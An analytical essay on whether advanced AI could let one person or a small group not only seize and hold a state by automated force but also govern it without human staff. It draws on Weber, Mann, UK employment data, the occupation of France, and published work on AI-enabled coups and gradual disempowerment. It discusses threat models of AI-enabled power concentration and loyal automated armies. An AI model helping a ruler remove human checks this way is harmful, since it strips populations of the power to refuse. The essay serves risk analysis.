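# Coercive control and the full work of governing a state with AI

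## What a state does besides using force

Coercive control is the ability to detect, deter and defeat resistance inside a territory. Governing a state includes coercive control, but also raising taxes, paying pensions, keeping a currency usable, settling disputes, running or overseeing schools and hospitals, and dealing with other countries. Most governments do all of this, and everyday speech calls it all "control", but an occupying army can have coercive control without being able to govern. It may put down every riot in a city and still be unable to keep the water running.

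The sociologists Max Weber and Michael Mann, who supply most of the vocabulary for this subject, both thought that governing a population takes more than holding it down. The distinction matters because some writers argue that advanced AI could let one person, or a handful, control a country with almost no human staff. Even if machines can do the work of soldiers and police, neither Weber nor Mann would count that alone as governing.

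### Weber on force and staff

The usual definition of the state comes from Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. A state, in this definition, is a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its own territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits.

Weber defined the state by force because he found no purpose common to all political bodies. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), an English translation of his systematic work, he pointed out that they have at some time pursued every conceivable end, from feeding people to patronising the arts. He considered force the means peculiar to them and their last resort, but "neither the sole, nor even the most usual, method of administration".

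The same book has a fuller but less often quoted definition, in which the state's "administrative staff" upholds the monopoly of force. Weber gives the reasoning in the Munich lecture, which is abridged in Hurst (2019), *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*. Lasting rule requires continuous administration, so a ruler must control both a staff and the material means of administering and fighting. The staff obey partly because they think the ruler has a right to command, but also for pay and honour, and Weber thought the fear of losing these was what finally tied them to the ruler. Where nobles or officials own the material means they use, the ruler has to share power with them. Modern states grew up as monarchs took these means away from their independent owners, until a single head controlled the whole apparatus.

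Weber allowed for rule without staff as a limiting case. He used the term "imperative control" for the probability that a given group of people will obey a command, and in principle one person can have that alone, as the head of a household does. His other example is a Bedouin chief who levies contributions on caravans passing his stronghold. The chief needs followers to compel the travellers, though Weber thought it conceivable that a single person could do it. A ruler with obedient armed machines would fit that description well. But the chief collects contributions from travellers without organising anything for them, and Weber kept the word "state" for a continuous organisation with a legal and administrative order.

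### Mann's two kinds of power

Weber's definition separates states from other bodies but is less useful for comparing one state with another. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, made a distinction for this purpose that many later writers have used. He argued that people who call a state powerful may mean either of two things.

Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Mann's example is Lewis Carroll's queen, who can have anyone within reach beheaded on command. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across its whole territory. A modern government can tax incomes at source, call up records on almost any resident and enforce its will nearly anywhere within a day. Mann says that no state before about 1850 could tax income and wealth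 in that way, including empires whose rulers could kill anyone they liked. Schroeder, in his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Mann, describes the contrast as power "over" society versus power "through" it.

The two vary independently, so they give four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: present-day capitalist democracies |
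| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union |

A feudal king governed mostly through magnates, clergy and towns, who supplied and controlled the means of rule. A Roman emperor had his own agents, but they needed help from other powerful groups to get far into provincial life. In a bureaucratic state, the administration reaches everywhere, but people outside it (voters, financiers, courts) largely decide its purpose. In an authoritarian state, all significant power runs through one chain of command, and its orders reach throughout society. These are ideal types, and Mann claims only that the historical cases approximate them.

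A single ruler with capable AI would presumably aim for Mann's authoritarian category. Mann thought that even the regimes closest to it, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power. He wrote that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He makes this point in passing and gives no figures, so it deserves less weight than his distinction between the two kinds of power.

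Infrastructural power has risen over the long run as states gained better techniques, including division of labour among their activities, writing, coinage, standard measures, and faster transport and messages, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend. States have also failed to keep these techniques to themselves. Writing began in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states and helped to hold the first empires together. By about the start of the first millennium BC, traders, village priests and small trading peoples were using simpler scripts, and their power came to rival that of the empires. This history gives rulers reason to doubt that they will remain the only ones with a new instrument of rule.

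Mann's article also gives the most direct answer to whether suppression is government. He distinguishes two ranges of military power. Within the short range, soldiers can control what people do from day to day, but this takes so much organised coercion, supply and local surplus that it works only in pockets and along the main routes. It was never very effective at controlling peasant agriculture, for example. The long range covers far more ground, but there military power can only make people hand over tribute, submit outwardly and refrain from rebelling, for fear of a punitive expedition. Mann's modern example was the Falklands War of 1982, two years before he wrote. He argued that Britain could defeat Argentina, and could do it again, but that the expedition could not give the islands a political future.

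This evidence all comes from armies of people, who must eat, sleep and travel. Cheap automated force (armed and police systems that act without soldiers or officers) might well extend the short range, perhaps by a lot. But it alone would not enable a state to run a farm it can watch.

### Seven functions

Mann lists four activities that have been most persistent among states: keeping order at home, fighting or deterring enemies abroad, maintaining communications in a broad sense (roads, message systems, coinage, weights and measures), and redistributing resources between regions, classes and age groups. For a ruler with hardly any staff a somewhat different list is more useful, because it has to include what a state needs in order to carry on at all, such as money and knowledge. The functions are these:

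- Force produces compliance under threat, and protection against armed rivals inside and outside the country.
- Administration produces the thing decided on, whether that is a pension payment, a building permit or a vaccinated child.
- Information gives the ruler a usable picture of who lives in the country, what they own and make, and what they think.
- Economic management produces a currency that people will accept and conditions in which goods get made and reach those who need them.
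- Revenue produces the means to pay for everything else.
- Legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has some right to rule, produces obedience that nobody has to enforce case by case.
- Diplomacy produces dealings with other governments, and through them trade, credit, treaties and some safety from attack.

Weber's caution against defining a state by its ends applies to this list too, and many states do several of these things badly. The functions also depend on one another. A tax office needs a record of what people earn, a currency to collect in, and someone to enforce payment when people refuse.

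### Who does the work: the United Kingdom

Public employment figures show roughly how a state's labour is divided, and the United Kingdom publishes unusually detailed ones. *Public sector employment, UK* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), reports that 6.19 million people worked in the public sector in March 2026, 18.0 per cent of everyone in employment. The table combines the ONS breakdown by industry with its list of civil service agencies; the split within public administration and the percentages are calculated from those figures.

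| Work | Headcount, March 2026 (thousands) | Share of public sector |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 149 | 2.4% |
| Police, including civilian staff | 280 | 4.5% |
| Prisons and probation | 74 | 1.2% |
| National Health Service | 2,068 | 33.4% |
| Other health and social work | 200 | 3.2% |
| Education | 1,662 | 26.8% |
| Tax collection and property valuation | 76 | 1.2% |
| Benefits | 98 | 1.6% |
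| Courts and tribunals | 19 | 0.3% |
| Other public administration, central and local | 991 | 16.0% |
| Construction and other public bodies | 573 | 9.3% |
| Total | 6,193 | 100% |

The rows fall slightly short of the total because of rounding and seasonal adjustment, and the agency list has no entry for Northern Ireland's own prisons or courts. Local services have no separate row. Councils and other local bodies employed 1.96 million people, but many of them work in schools and are counted under education. The total has barely changed since then. The September edition of ONS's *Public sector employment, UK* (2026) puts it at 6.21 million for June.

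The armed forces, police and prisons together employ about 503,000 people, or 8 per cent of everyone on the public payroll, so a count of enforcers leaves out the other 92 per cent.

Many people outside uniform also support coercion. A broader count that included the defence ministry's civilians, the whole of the Home Office (the interior ministry), the National Crime Agency, the prosecutors and the courts would bring the share to a little over 10 per cent. Counting full-time equivalents instead of heads, to allow for the many part-timers in hospitals and schools, puts the original three groups at about 9 per cent.

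A more serious objection is that Britain runs its health service and most of its schools through the state, and other countries do not. The 92 per cent figure therefore partly reflects how Britain organises these services. Without health, social work and education, the armed forces, police and prisons make up about 22 per cent of the remaining staff. Even on this narrower view of what a state is for, more than three quarters of the staff do something other than enforcement.

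Staff numbers are also a poor guide to importance. The foreign ministry and its agencies employ fewer than 9,000 people, and the Debt Management Office, which handles the government's borrowing, employs about 125. A ruler might replace either workforce with software long before replacing the nurses, and doing it badly could still have very large consequences.

The table also does not show how many people a ruler needs to stay in power. If every teacher stopped work tomorrow, the government would still be in power next month. The same is true of planning officers, museum staff and most inspectors. Stopping benefits or closing hospitals would do harm sooner, but the population would suffer first, and a ruler with enough force might stay in power anyway. The headcount measures the work of governing a country like Britain. The number of people a ruler needs to stay in power is probably much smaller,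 and an argument that establishes that number does not establish how many people are needed to govern.

The following discussion assumes that the machines obey the ruler. Whether anyone could build AI systems that reliably do so is a large, separate question, and a ruler whose machines had other aims would not be in control. The assumption is generous. It removes the problem that Weber put at the centre of staffing a state, since obedient machines need neither salaries nor honours to stay loyal. Even then, people or machines must still do the work of governing.

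## What the arguments for near-zero human staff assume

Several writers on AI think that machines could do nearly all the work of governing a state, so that one person or a tiny group would need almost no human staff. Nobody has set out this near-zero-headcount argument in full under that name. Its parts come from four works that were written mostly to warn of a danger and give much less space to how such a state would operate.

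The most detailed argument is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar assess the risk that one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the wider problem for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats loyal automated armies and bureaucracies as one of many challenges that very fast technological progress would bring. Agreement among these three works counts for less than agreement among fully independent ones would, because Hadshar wrote or co-wrote two of them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite her work with Davidson and Finnveden on how a small group might seize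 power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a different worry, that people will slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone plotting it.

### The shared premises

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every ruler today depends on a large number of people, who fight, administer and work.
2. These people can refuse, and the possibility that they will refuse limits what a ruler can do.
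3. AI and robots will become able to do what these people do.
4. A ruler can have machines that obey nobody else.
5. A ruler with such machines no longer needs the people, and their refusal no longer matters.

The first two premises have the best support. According to Forethought, military force depends on personnel, government action on civil servants, and economic output on a broad workforce. Kulveit and colleagues add that states depend on people for taxes, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Those staff can overthrow a government, stand by while others do it, or refuse particular orders. Ordinary officials have a less visible power, because someone has to decide how a rule applies to a particular case. Weber likewise held that rulers had to keep a staff paid and honoured.

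The fourth premise is the assumption of obedient machines, which stands here without further argument. (Forethought does not think that such obedience to one person would come about by default. It expects pressure for AI systems to follow the law, and worries that leaders will get their way regardless.)

The phrase "what these people do" in the third premise covers the work of a rifleman, a tax inspector and a water engineer, and it matters a great deal which of them the machines can replace.

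### Seizing, holding and replacing

The four works contain three separate claims about what a small group could do with such machines: that it could seize the state, meaning the offices that issue orders; that it could hold the state against people who resist; and that it could replace the civil servants and workers the state depends on.

Seizing power takes fewer people than running a state. Forethought argues that AI could pose a serious coup risk even in a partly automated military, because a few battalions have been enough in the past when other forces did not intervene. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. None of these soldiers had to do the work of the state's clerks, teachers and customs officers.

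Hadshar writes in the profile that a small group might take over a government using only AI workforces, with no human help. But she adds that there could still be a long path from there to making all the important decisions about the future, because no single institution makes them today. She is discussing power over the whole world rather than how to run one country, but a smaller version of the same gap exists inside a country. Firms, households, councils and hospitals make most of the decisions that keep it going, and seizing the government does not give a new ruler the ability to make them.

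Holding a state takes more force than seizing one, over more ground and for longer, but force is still the main requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a dictator with an army and police force of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty and put down uprisings. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with good enough AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government. For this purpose, the ruler needs machines that can watch, guard, arrest and fight, plus whatever keeps them running, but not the ability to do administrative work such as issuing passports.

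In the profile, Hadshar argues that if machines carry out all economic and military activity, strikes and uprisings will be ineffective because people will have no valuable labour to withhold and no compelling force to exert. But machines could take over one kind of activity years before the other. Automated force is enough to defeat an uprising, but a ruler facing a strike by power-station engineers must have machines that can run the stations, threaten the engineers back to work, or do without the electricity. A well-guarded ruler with private generators might well outlast a general strike, and would then keep control of the state without being able to supply the country with power.

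Replacing the staff is a much bigger task. Forethought argues that advanced AI would make it technologically possible to replace human workers with systems loyal to one person, and that after a coup the new ruler could do without even loyal supporters. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to be able to take over a wide range of state functions. They say the result might look good on the surface, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services. To replace the staff, the ruler's machines would have to do the work of everyone on the public payroll and much of what everyone else does, including assessing taxes, marking exams, turning patients and repairing water mains. That requires assuming full substitution, meaning that AI and robots can do all the work that humans now do, including physical work.

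In Britain, machines that replaced the armed forces, police and prison staff would do the work of about half a million people. To replace all human workers, machines would also have to do the work of the other 5.7 million public employees and, by the same official count, roughly 28 million people outside the public sector, including those at the farms, shops, power companies and haulage firms that the state and its subjects both depend on.

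### Which of the texts assume full substitution

In its report, Forethought openly assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the domains that matter most for seizing political control. It lists public administration among these domains, along with weapons development and cyber offence. It also assumes that such AI can do physical work by controlling robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Forethought acknowledges that all this goes far beyond the AI systems that existed when it wrote the report.

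What MacAskill and Moorhouse assume is less clear. They write that dictators now rely on a coalition of supporters, but would no longer need one if obedient AI could perform "key functions of the state". They do not say which functions are key. If they mean the functions that keep a dictator in office, automated force may be enough. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that the coalition administers the state, and AI would have to do far more to replace it in that role. Their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not resolve this. It requires performance at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they discuss factories and physical production separately, in an argument about an "industrial explosion".

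Kulveit and colleagues' argument also doesn't require AI to replace all state staff, so it could be right even if the near-zero-headcount argument is wrong. It concerns how much a state depends on its people, which is a matter of degree. A government that got its money from the profits of AI companies, much as a rentier state gets its money from oil, and used machines as police would have less reason to care what citizens wanted, even if people still staffed every hospital.

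Kulveit and colleagues also raise a difficulty for any ruler who replaces the staff. Politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting them, and eventually for explaining what the law is. The researchers suspect that people, including the politicians themselves, would then gradually lose control of decisions, and that this could happen even if each system followed its local instructions correctly. A single person giving general orders to a fully automated administration seems more exposed to this than a parliament with committees. Assuming that the machines obey does not fully remove the problem, because they would still have to settle many questions that no order covered.

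Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours contains the only forecasts of full substitution in this group of texts, taken from a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The forecasts show how unsettled expert opinion is. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, the 50 per cent date was 2116, with about a 20 per cent chance before 2050. The two dates are 69 years apart, although one would expect them to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Perhaps the respondents expected a long delay between machines being able to do a job and being used for it. It seems at least as likely that many of them had no firm view and that the wording of the question made the difference. The survey dates from 2023, and AI has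 advanced quickly since then. Hadshar notes that several heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. Her argument does not depend on either date. She thinks AI could automate a large share of human labour even if it never automates all of it. That is a reasonable basis for worrying about concentrated power, but it is not enough for a state with almost no staff.

### Five to fifty billion workers

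According to a diagram in the Forethought report, one AI project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent system by 2030, which would amount to 5 to 50 billion workers. Each copy counts as five workers because a machine can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times the roughly 1,800 hours that the average American works. Even 5 billion is more than the number of people who now have jobs worldwide.

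The estimate depends heavily on each copy being as efficient as the human brain, meaning that it does a person's thinking with no more computing than a brain uses. Nobody knows well how much that is, and Forethought works with a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At the low figure, ten billion copies require about 10²³ operations per second in total. If a brain really uses 10¹⁷, the same hardware can run only one million copies, equivalent to 5 million workers, which is fewer than the British public sector employs. A footnote in the report gives the full range of 5 million to 50 billion workers, and the main text refers to "millions or billions" of copies, but the diagram shows the favourable end.

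However, Forethought also expects the copies to be much more skilled than the average worker, which could raise their output by another factor of ten or more. Desk work also needs far fewer workers than a whole state does. In the British figures, tax collection, benefits, courts and the rest of public administration employ about 1.2 million people. Even 5 million artificial workers could do that work, if the condition about efficiency holds and they are as capable as the report assumes. So even on a very pessimistic reading, the estimate still supports the argument that office labour could become abundant.

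Forethought says much less about the rest of a state's work. Copying software takes only computing time, but somebody has to build, ship and repair each robot. Forethought relies on a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd, who put the running cost of a humanoid robot at about $18 an hour and thought it could fall below $1 with mass production. Forethought concedes that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks, so a low hourly cost would not be enough to replace people in work that robots still can't do.

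Work also requires more than labour. A million extra benefits assessors cannot pay a claimant who appears in no register, and a hospital with unlimited staff still needs drugs, beds and clean water. Some work takes time however many workers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that abundant cognitive labour would speed up mathematics a great deal but would do less for fields that depend on slow experiments. They add that people and political institutions are hard to speed up at all. Much of government is similarly slow, because concrete has to set and children take years to grow up.

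Kulveit and colleagues note that states rely on widespread voluntary compliance for basic functions such as keeping order and collecting taxes. A count of officials leaves out this cooperation, such as taxpayers filling in their forms honestly. Abundant AI labour could partly make up for its loss, because a state with a spare inspector for every household could check things that it now has to take on trust.

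Finally, the estimate is for the computing power of a leading AI project. A ruler in most countries would not have one and would have to rent AI services from a foreign company or government, which could cut off access. The ruler would then depend on one foreign supplier instead of many local employees.

### The step from holding to replacing

A sceptic can object that these writers show how a ruler could keep control of a state, but write as if they had shown how the ruler could run it. The clearest example is MacAskill and Moorhouse's discussion of the dictator's coalition, which administers the state and prevents uprisings. They argue that AI could end the dictator's need for this coalition, but their worked example, an automated army and police force, only covers preventing uprisings.

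Parts of the Forethought report are open to the same objection. When the report explains how loyal AI in government would increase a state's power, it lists surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents. In one of its invented scenarios, a president replaces staff throughout the executive branch with AI. The obstacles he meets are press criticism, resignations and a skeptical judiciary. The scenario does not mention whether the government still pays pensions the following month.

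The Forethought paper arguably does not skip the step from coercive control to full governance, because it states at the start that its AI surpasses experts in public administration and can do manual work through robots. If machines can do everything that people do, and obey one person, then that person can govern without civil servants, and the paper needs no separate argument about pensions. The paper is also about coups, and most of its recommendations, such as audits for hidden loyalties and shared control of military AI, make sense whether or not a successful plotter could run a health service afterwards.

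The reply is logically valid, but it makes the claim about replacing the staff exactly as likely as full substitution, and the evidence for the other two claims doesn't make that any more likely. The coups in Dahomey and Ghana are evidence about seizing a state, and a demonstration that drones can police a city would be evidence about holding one, but neither helps establish whether a machine can nurse a stroke patient or find a leak under a street.

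The gap also matters because of timing. If a partly automated army is enough for a coup, as Forethought argues, a coup could come before AI can fully replace human staff. The report seems to allow for this, since it describes a ruler who starts with some human support and later uses further automation to replace everyone, including close allies. The period in between might be short, because Forethought thinks many capabilities could arrive at about the same time once AI can do AI research. If progress is slower, the period could last for decades, and the ruler would need people throughout.

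Hadshar points out in the 80,000 Hours profile that automation could raise the value of human labour, perhaps only for a time, if the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. If the ministries were automated but power line repair were not, the engineers who repair the lines would have more bargaining power than before. But a ruler with automated force could also threaten them more easily than earlier rulers could. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the work. It is easier to force someone to dig a trench, where a guard can see the result, than to find a fault that only an expert would notice.

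### Three levels of capability

The case for near-zero human staff depends heavily on what machines can do, which can be divided into three levels. At the first, automated force only, machines patrol, guard, watch and fight, and people do all other work. At the second, force and office work, AI can also do whatever a competent official does at a desk, such as deciding claims, assessing tax returns, drafting regulations and keeping accounts. At the third, full substitution, machines can do all the work that people do.

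AI could reach the levels in a different order. It might well be able to do a government's paperwork before it can police a city, but a ruler with automated offices and human soldiers would still depend on the soldiers, so the argument doesn't cover that case.

The British public payroll gives a rough measure of the second level. Tax, benefits, courts and public administration add about 19 per cent of public employees to the 8 per cent in enforcement. The remaining 73 per cent work mostly in health, social care and education. These categories don't exactly match the work that could be automated, since hospitals employ many clerks and some teaching could happen on a screen, while some public administrators work outdoors. Still, automating both offices and police would probably leave well over half of the work to people.

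The entries in the table below are judgements about what each level could supply at best. Legitimacy and diplomacy change least from left to right because they depend on decisions by subjects and foreign governments, which extra labour can influence but not make.

| Function | Automated force only | Force and office work | Full substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Machines provide it while people keep them supplied and repaired | Machines also plan operations and manage supplies | Machines also build and repair one another |
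| Administration | People do it, willingly or under threat | AI handles claims, permits and payments; people still nurse, build and repair | Machines can do all the labour |
| Information | Machines see movements and gatherings | AI also analyses records, accounts and messages | Machines also inspect on the spot; private opinion stays hard to read |
| Economic management | The ruler can guard depots and forbid trades | AI can run budgets and a central bank; people still make the goods | Machines can make and deliver goods as well |
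| Revenue | The ruler can seize goods and guard mines that people work | AI can assess and collect taxes on what people earn | The ruler can live on what the machines produce |
| Legitimacy | Fear brings outward submission | Propaganda and quicker services may win some support | Plentiful goods may win more; belief still rests with the population |
| Diplomacy | The ruler can deter attack | AI can also draft, analyse and negotiate | The ruler has more to trade; other governments still choose whether to deal |

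## What force can extract and what it needs to keep running

A ruler with an army and police force of obedient machines could stop people from doing many things. Making them do things is harder, and how hard depends on the work. Threats can enforce a curfew or a grain levy because a guard can see that the street is empty and can count the sacks, but the guard would have trouble telling whether a chemist was trying her best.

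### Which work a threat can secure

Economists treat this as a problem of monitoring, because an employer or ruler can't fully observe what a worker does. They call the unobserved part "hidden action". *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) applied the idea to conquered countries. Farm labour and basic factory work consist of simple physical tasks, so an overseer can easily judge how much someone has done and how well. Much skilled work is less routine, and a supervisor who finds an engineer staring out of the window often can't tell whether she is idling or working through a difficult problem.

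A small calculation shows why this matters to a ruler who relies on punishment. Suppose that doing a job properly costs the worker one unit of effort. The ruler imposes a penalty F on shirkers with probability p and, by mistake, on honest workers with probability q. The threat makes honest work worthwhile only if

(p − q) × F > 1

For a grain levy, p might be 0.9 and q 0.05. A penalty of about 1.2 is enough, and an honest farmer can expect to lose only 0.06 through mistaken punishment. For engineering design, p might be 0.3 and q 0.25. The penalty must exceed 20, and an engineer who does everything right can still expect 5 units of punishment, five times the burden of the work itself. She has reason to leave the country, hide her training, or concentrate on whatever the inspectors measure. These numbers are invented, but the result is similar whenever the ruler can barely tell good work from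 bad.

Initiative is even harder to compel, because the ruler can't specify it in advance. If only one technician has noticed a fault, nobody else knows to order her to report it or to punish her for keeping quiet.

AI could improve the ruler's odds by making inspection easier. Software could watch every workbench and check every calculation, which would raise p and lower q. Some difficult expert work is also easy to check, such as a pump repair, because the pump either runs or doesn't. But often the checker has to understand the job about as well as the worker does, and an AI system that good could probably do the job itself. Easier monitoring therefore lets a ruler compel more kinds of work, though some of that gain would come only once the ruler had little need for the workers being watched.

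The weakness of threats is easy to overstate, because a ruler can get a lot of poor work out of a frightened population, and for some purposes poor work is enough. *Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d'État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, an unfinished online post that reads like a parody of arguments about AI alignment, starts from the premise that fear secures loyalty very imprecisely. It concludes that we should find few or no dictatorships over large, capable countries, but history has plenty of them.

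### What Germany took from occupied France

The best evidence on how much force can extract from an industrial economy comes from wartime occupations. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied five cases: German-occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied western Europe, and the Soviet sphere in eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can repress opposition and compel a defeated society to collaborate. Many scholars had thought that conquering a modern country would be unprofitable because of nationalist resistance, strikes and foot-dragging. Liberman attributed poor returns, such as those in wartime Belgium and at the start of the Ruhr occupation, to a lack of ruthlessness.

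France between 1940 and 1944 is the most striking example of what force can extract. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares the yearly payments to Germany with official French national income.

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
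| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The shares are somewhat too high, because official GDP leaves out a large black market. Even so, the inflation-adjusted total was 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. France had paid much smaller indemnities after its defeats in 1815 and 1871, about a fifth and a quarter of one year's GDP. Weimar Germany, which the Allies never fully occupied, defaulted on its reparations after the First World War. Force clearly affected how much a defeated country handed over.

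Soldiers directly collected rather little of what Germany took from occupied France. Germany demanded "occupation costs" of 400 million francs a day, far more than the occupation actually cost, and left the French government at Vichy to find the money. The Banque de France, the central bank, credited the sums to a German account, and German agencies used them to buy French goods at an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by about half or more. The head of the German economic delegation told French negotiators that with this money "the Germans will be able to buy the whole of France". Booty came to an estimated 154 billion francs at 1938 prices, most of it seized in the first year. The payments came to 479 billion at prices of about the same date, roughly three times as much.

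French officials made this possible. They funded about 30 per cent of government spending in these years through taxes, 36 per cent through borrowing and 34 per cent by creating money. To stop the new money from driving up prices, they froze wages and prices, rationed goods, and steered savings into government bonds. Short-term government bonds made up a third of banks' bond holdings in 1938 and 90 per cent by the end of 1943. In January 1942 the finance ministry revised the tax on farm profits, and revenue from it rose from about 30 million francs to over a billion within the year. An occupying army could not easily have done that, because it would have needed to know what each farm earned.

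The officials had their own reasons to keep working. Yves Bouthillier, the first of Vichy's two main finance ministers, thought that an accommodating French government would be less of a burden than direct German administration. Both ministers wanted to protect the franc and the savers who held bonds. Others hoped for a good place in a German-run Europe. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, a summary of the finished research, French leaders who expected a quick British surrender handed over far more money and manpower than the armistice required.

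The published version of *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008) concludes, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), that France probably paid about as much as a victor can take from a defeated country while keeping its state in working order. The need to keep the state working matters a great deal for anyone hoping to rule by force alone. Germany could take a third or more of French output because it kept the tax office, central bank and banking system staffed and running.

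Seizing workers went less smoothly. In 1942 Vichy offered to send Germany three French workers for each prisoner of war it returned. Too few went, so in February 1943 the government introduced compulsory labour service. Occhino and colleagues note that this convinced many Frenchmen to join the resistance. About 1.4 million French people, including prisoners of war, were working in Germany that year, roughly a tenth of France's labour force. Albert Speer, the German munitions minister, soon found that the draft was taking men from French factories whose output he wanted, so he exempted workers in selected plants.

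German wartime surveys cited in the same research count against the monitoring argument. They put the productivity of French workers in Germany at 80 to 100 per cent of German levels, which is high given that many of these workers were prisoners or conscripts. Occhino and colleagues advise caution about the surveys, in part because of the surveyors' racism. Much of the work was also in factories, where a foreman can count the output. The figure suggests that compulsion works well for routine industrial work, which still makes up a fair part of any economy, but we can infer little from it about research or design.

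Brooks raised two objections to Liberman's wider case. First, countries that collapse quickly in war may also be the least inclined to resist afterwards, so a sample of successful conquests could exaggerate how easy exploitation is. Britain might have been much harder to exploit than France if Germany had managed to invade it in 1940. Second, the only case after 1945, the Soviet sphere, fits Liberman's argument badly. Moscow took a good deal from East Germany immediately after the war, and Soviet troops kept eastern Europe fairly quiet for four decades. But in 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked to read an estimate that his country was subsidising its allies there by $17 billion a year.

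If a ruler seized his own country with automated force, the civil servants would probably come to work the next morning, as they did for the German authorities in 1940, because most would need the salary and might fear the alternative. Coercion could then bring in a great deal of revenue for some years, but the ruler would still be governing through a large human staff.

### The dispute over the rifleman

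*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that machines will change this bargain between rulers and populations. The post starts from a familiar account of democracy's rise, in which armoured cavalry favoured aristocrats, but gunpowder weapons made armies depend on large numbers of ordinary men, and knights could no longer reliably put down peasant revolts. Mass-produced smart weapons might reverse this change, because robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and states may be able to identify and destroy dissenters fairly cheaply. The post adds that mass protest might then become easy to ignore, while a lone hacker or saboteur could still disrupt large systems.

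Commenters on the post dispute the history. One points out that Athens relied on well-trained heavy infantry who were also its voters, so democracy may arise because rulers have to please skilled soldiers rather than because armies are large. Another asks why Europe had so little democracy in 1500, when pikes and guns had already beaten the knights. These doubts are reasonable, but they don't settle what effect robots would have.

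The most substantial objection, from one commenter, is that the post exaggerates how useful drones and robots are in an occupation. The commenter argues that winning the war is easier than convincing the conquered population that the government is legitimate, and that an occupier who fails to convince them "basically cannot draw any sort of power from modern economies". The commenter sees no reason to think robots would be better than riflemen at persuading people to cooperate.

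This is too strong as stated. Few French people thought that Germany had a right to rule them, yet Germany drew a great deal of power from the French economy. The commenter could answer that the payments came through Vichy, which had a legitimacy the Germans lacked, and that seems partly right. Marshal Pétain's government had inherited a working state, and much of the French political class thought that cooperation served the national interest. *To Dictate the Peace* (Marcum 2015) generalises the point by treating local elites as the occupier's agents, who expect complying to harm them at home and abroad. It uses this model to explain why the Allies got what they wanted from France in 1815–18 and the United States did not in Iraq after 2003. An occupier may be able to do without the population's approval if it can find local administrators whom the population will obey.

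A defender of the post replies that a ruler with robots might not want much from the population. If robots can secure the mines and the mines supply the materials for more robots, popularity matters less to military strength. The objector answers that no practical number of robots can protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the owner is willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Another participant says the crux is that willingness, and I think they're right.

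Human soldiers sometimes refuse to massacre civilians, so ordering a massacre is risky for a ruler. If obedient machines replaced the soldiers, the decision would rest with one person. Mass killing would also destroy whatever the ruler hoped to gain from the population's work, but that loss matters less to a ruler who wants only the ore. Another commenter notes that the whole argument depends on how much human work is still needed to make and deploy the robots.

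### Seeing and enforcing

Surveillance alone does not make people obey. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers to watch people, but that "seeing is not enforcing". A regime still relies on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Software may identify a strike organiser within seconds, but someone still has to go to her flat, arrest her and guard her, and a policeman whose brother is on strike may falsely report that she was not at home.

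Automated enforcers would remove this part of the problem if they obeyed, because robots have no relatives on strike and take no bribes. They would still have to get through the door, and they might come for the wrong person, a risk that Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, thinks no system of prediction can avoid. Arresting the organiser also would not get the strikers to do good work.

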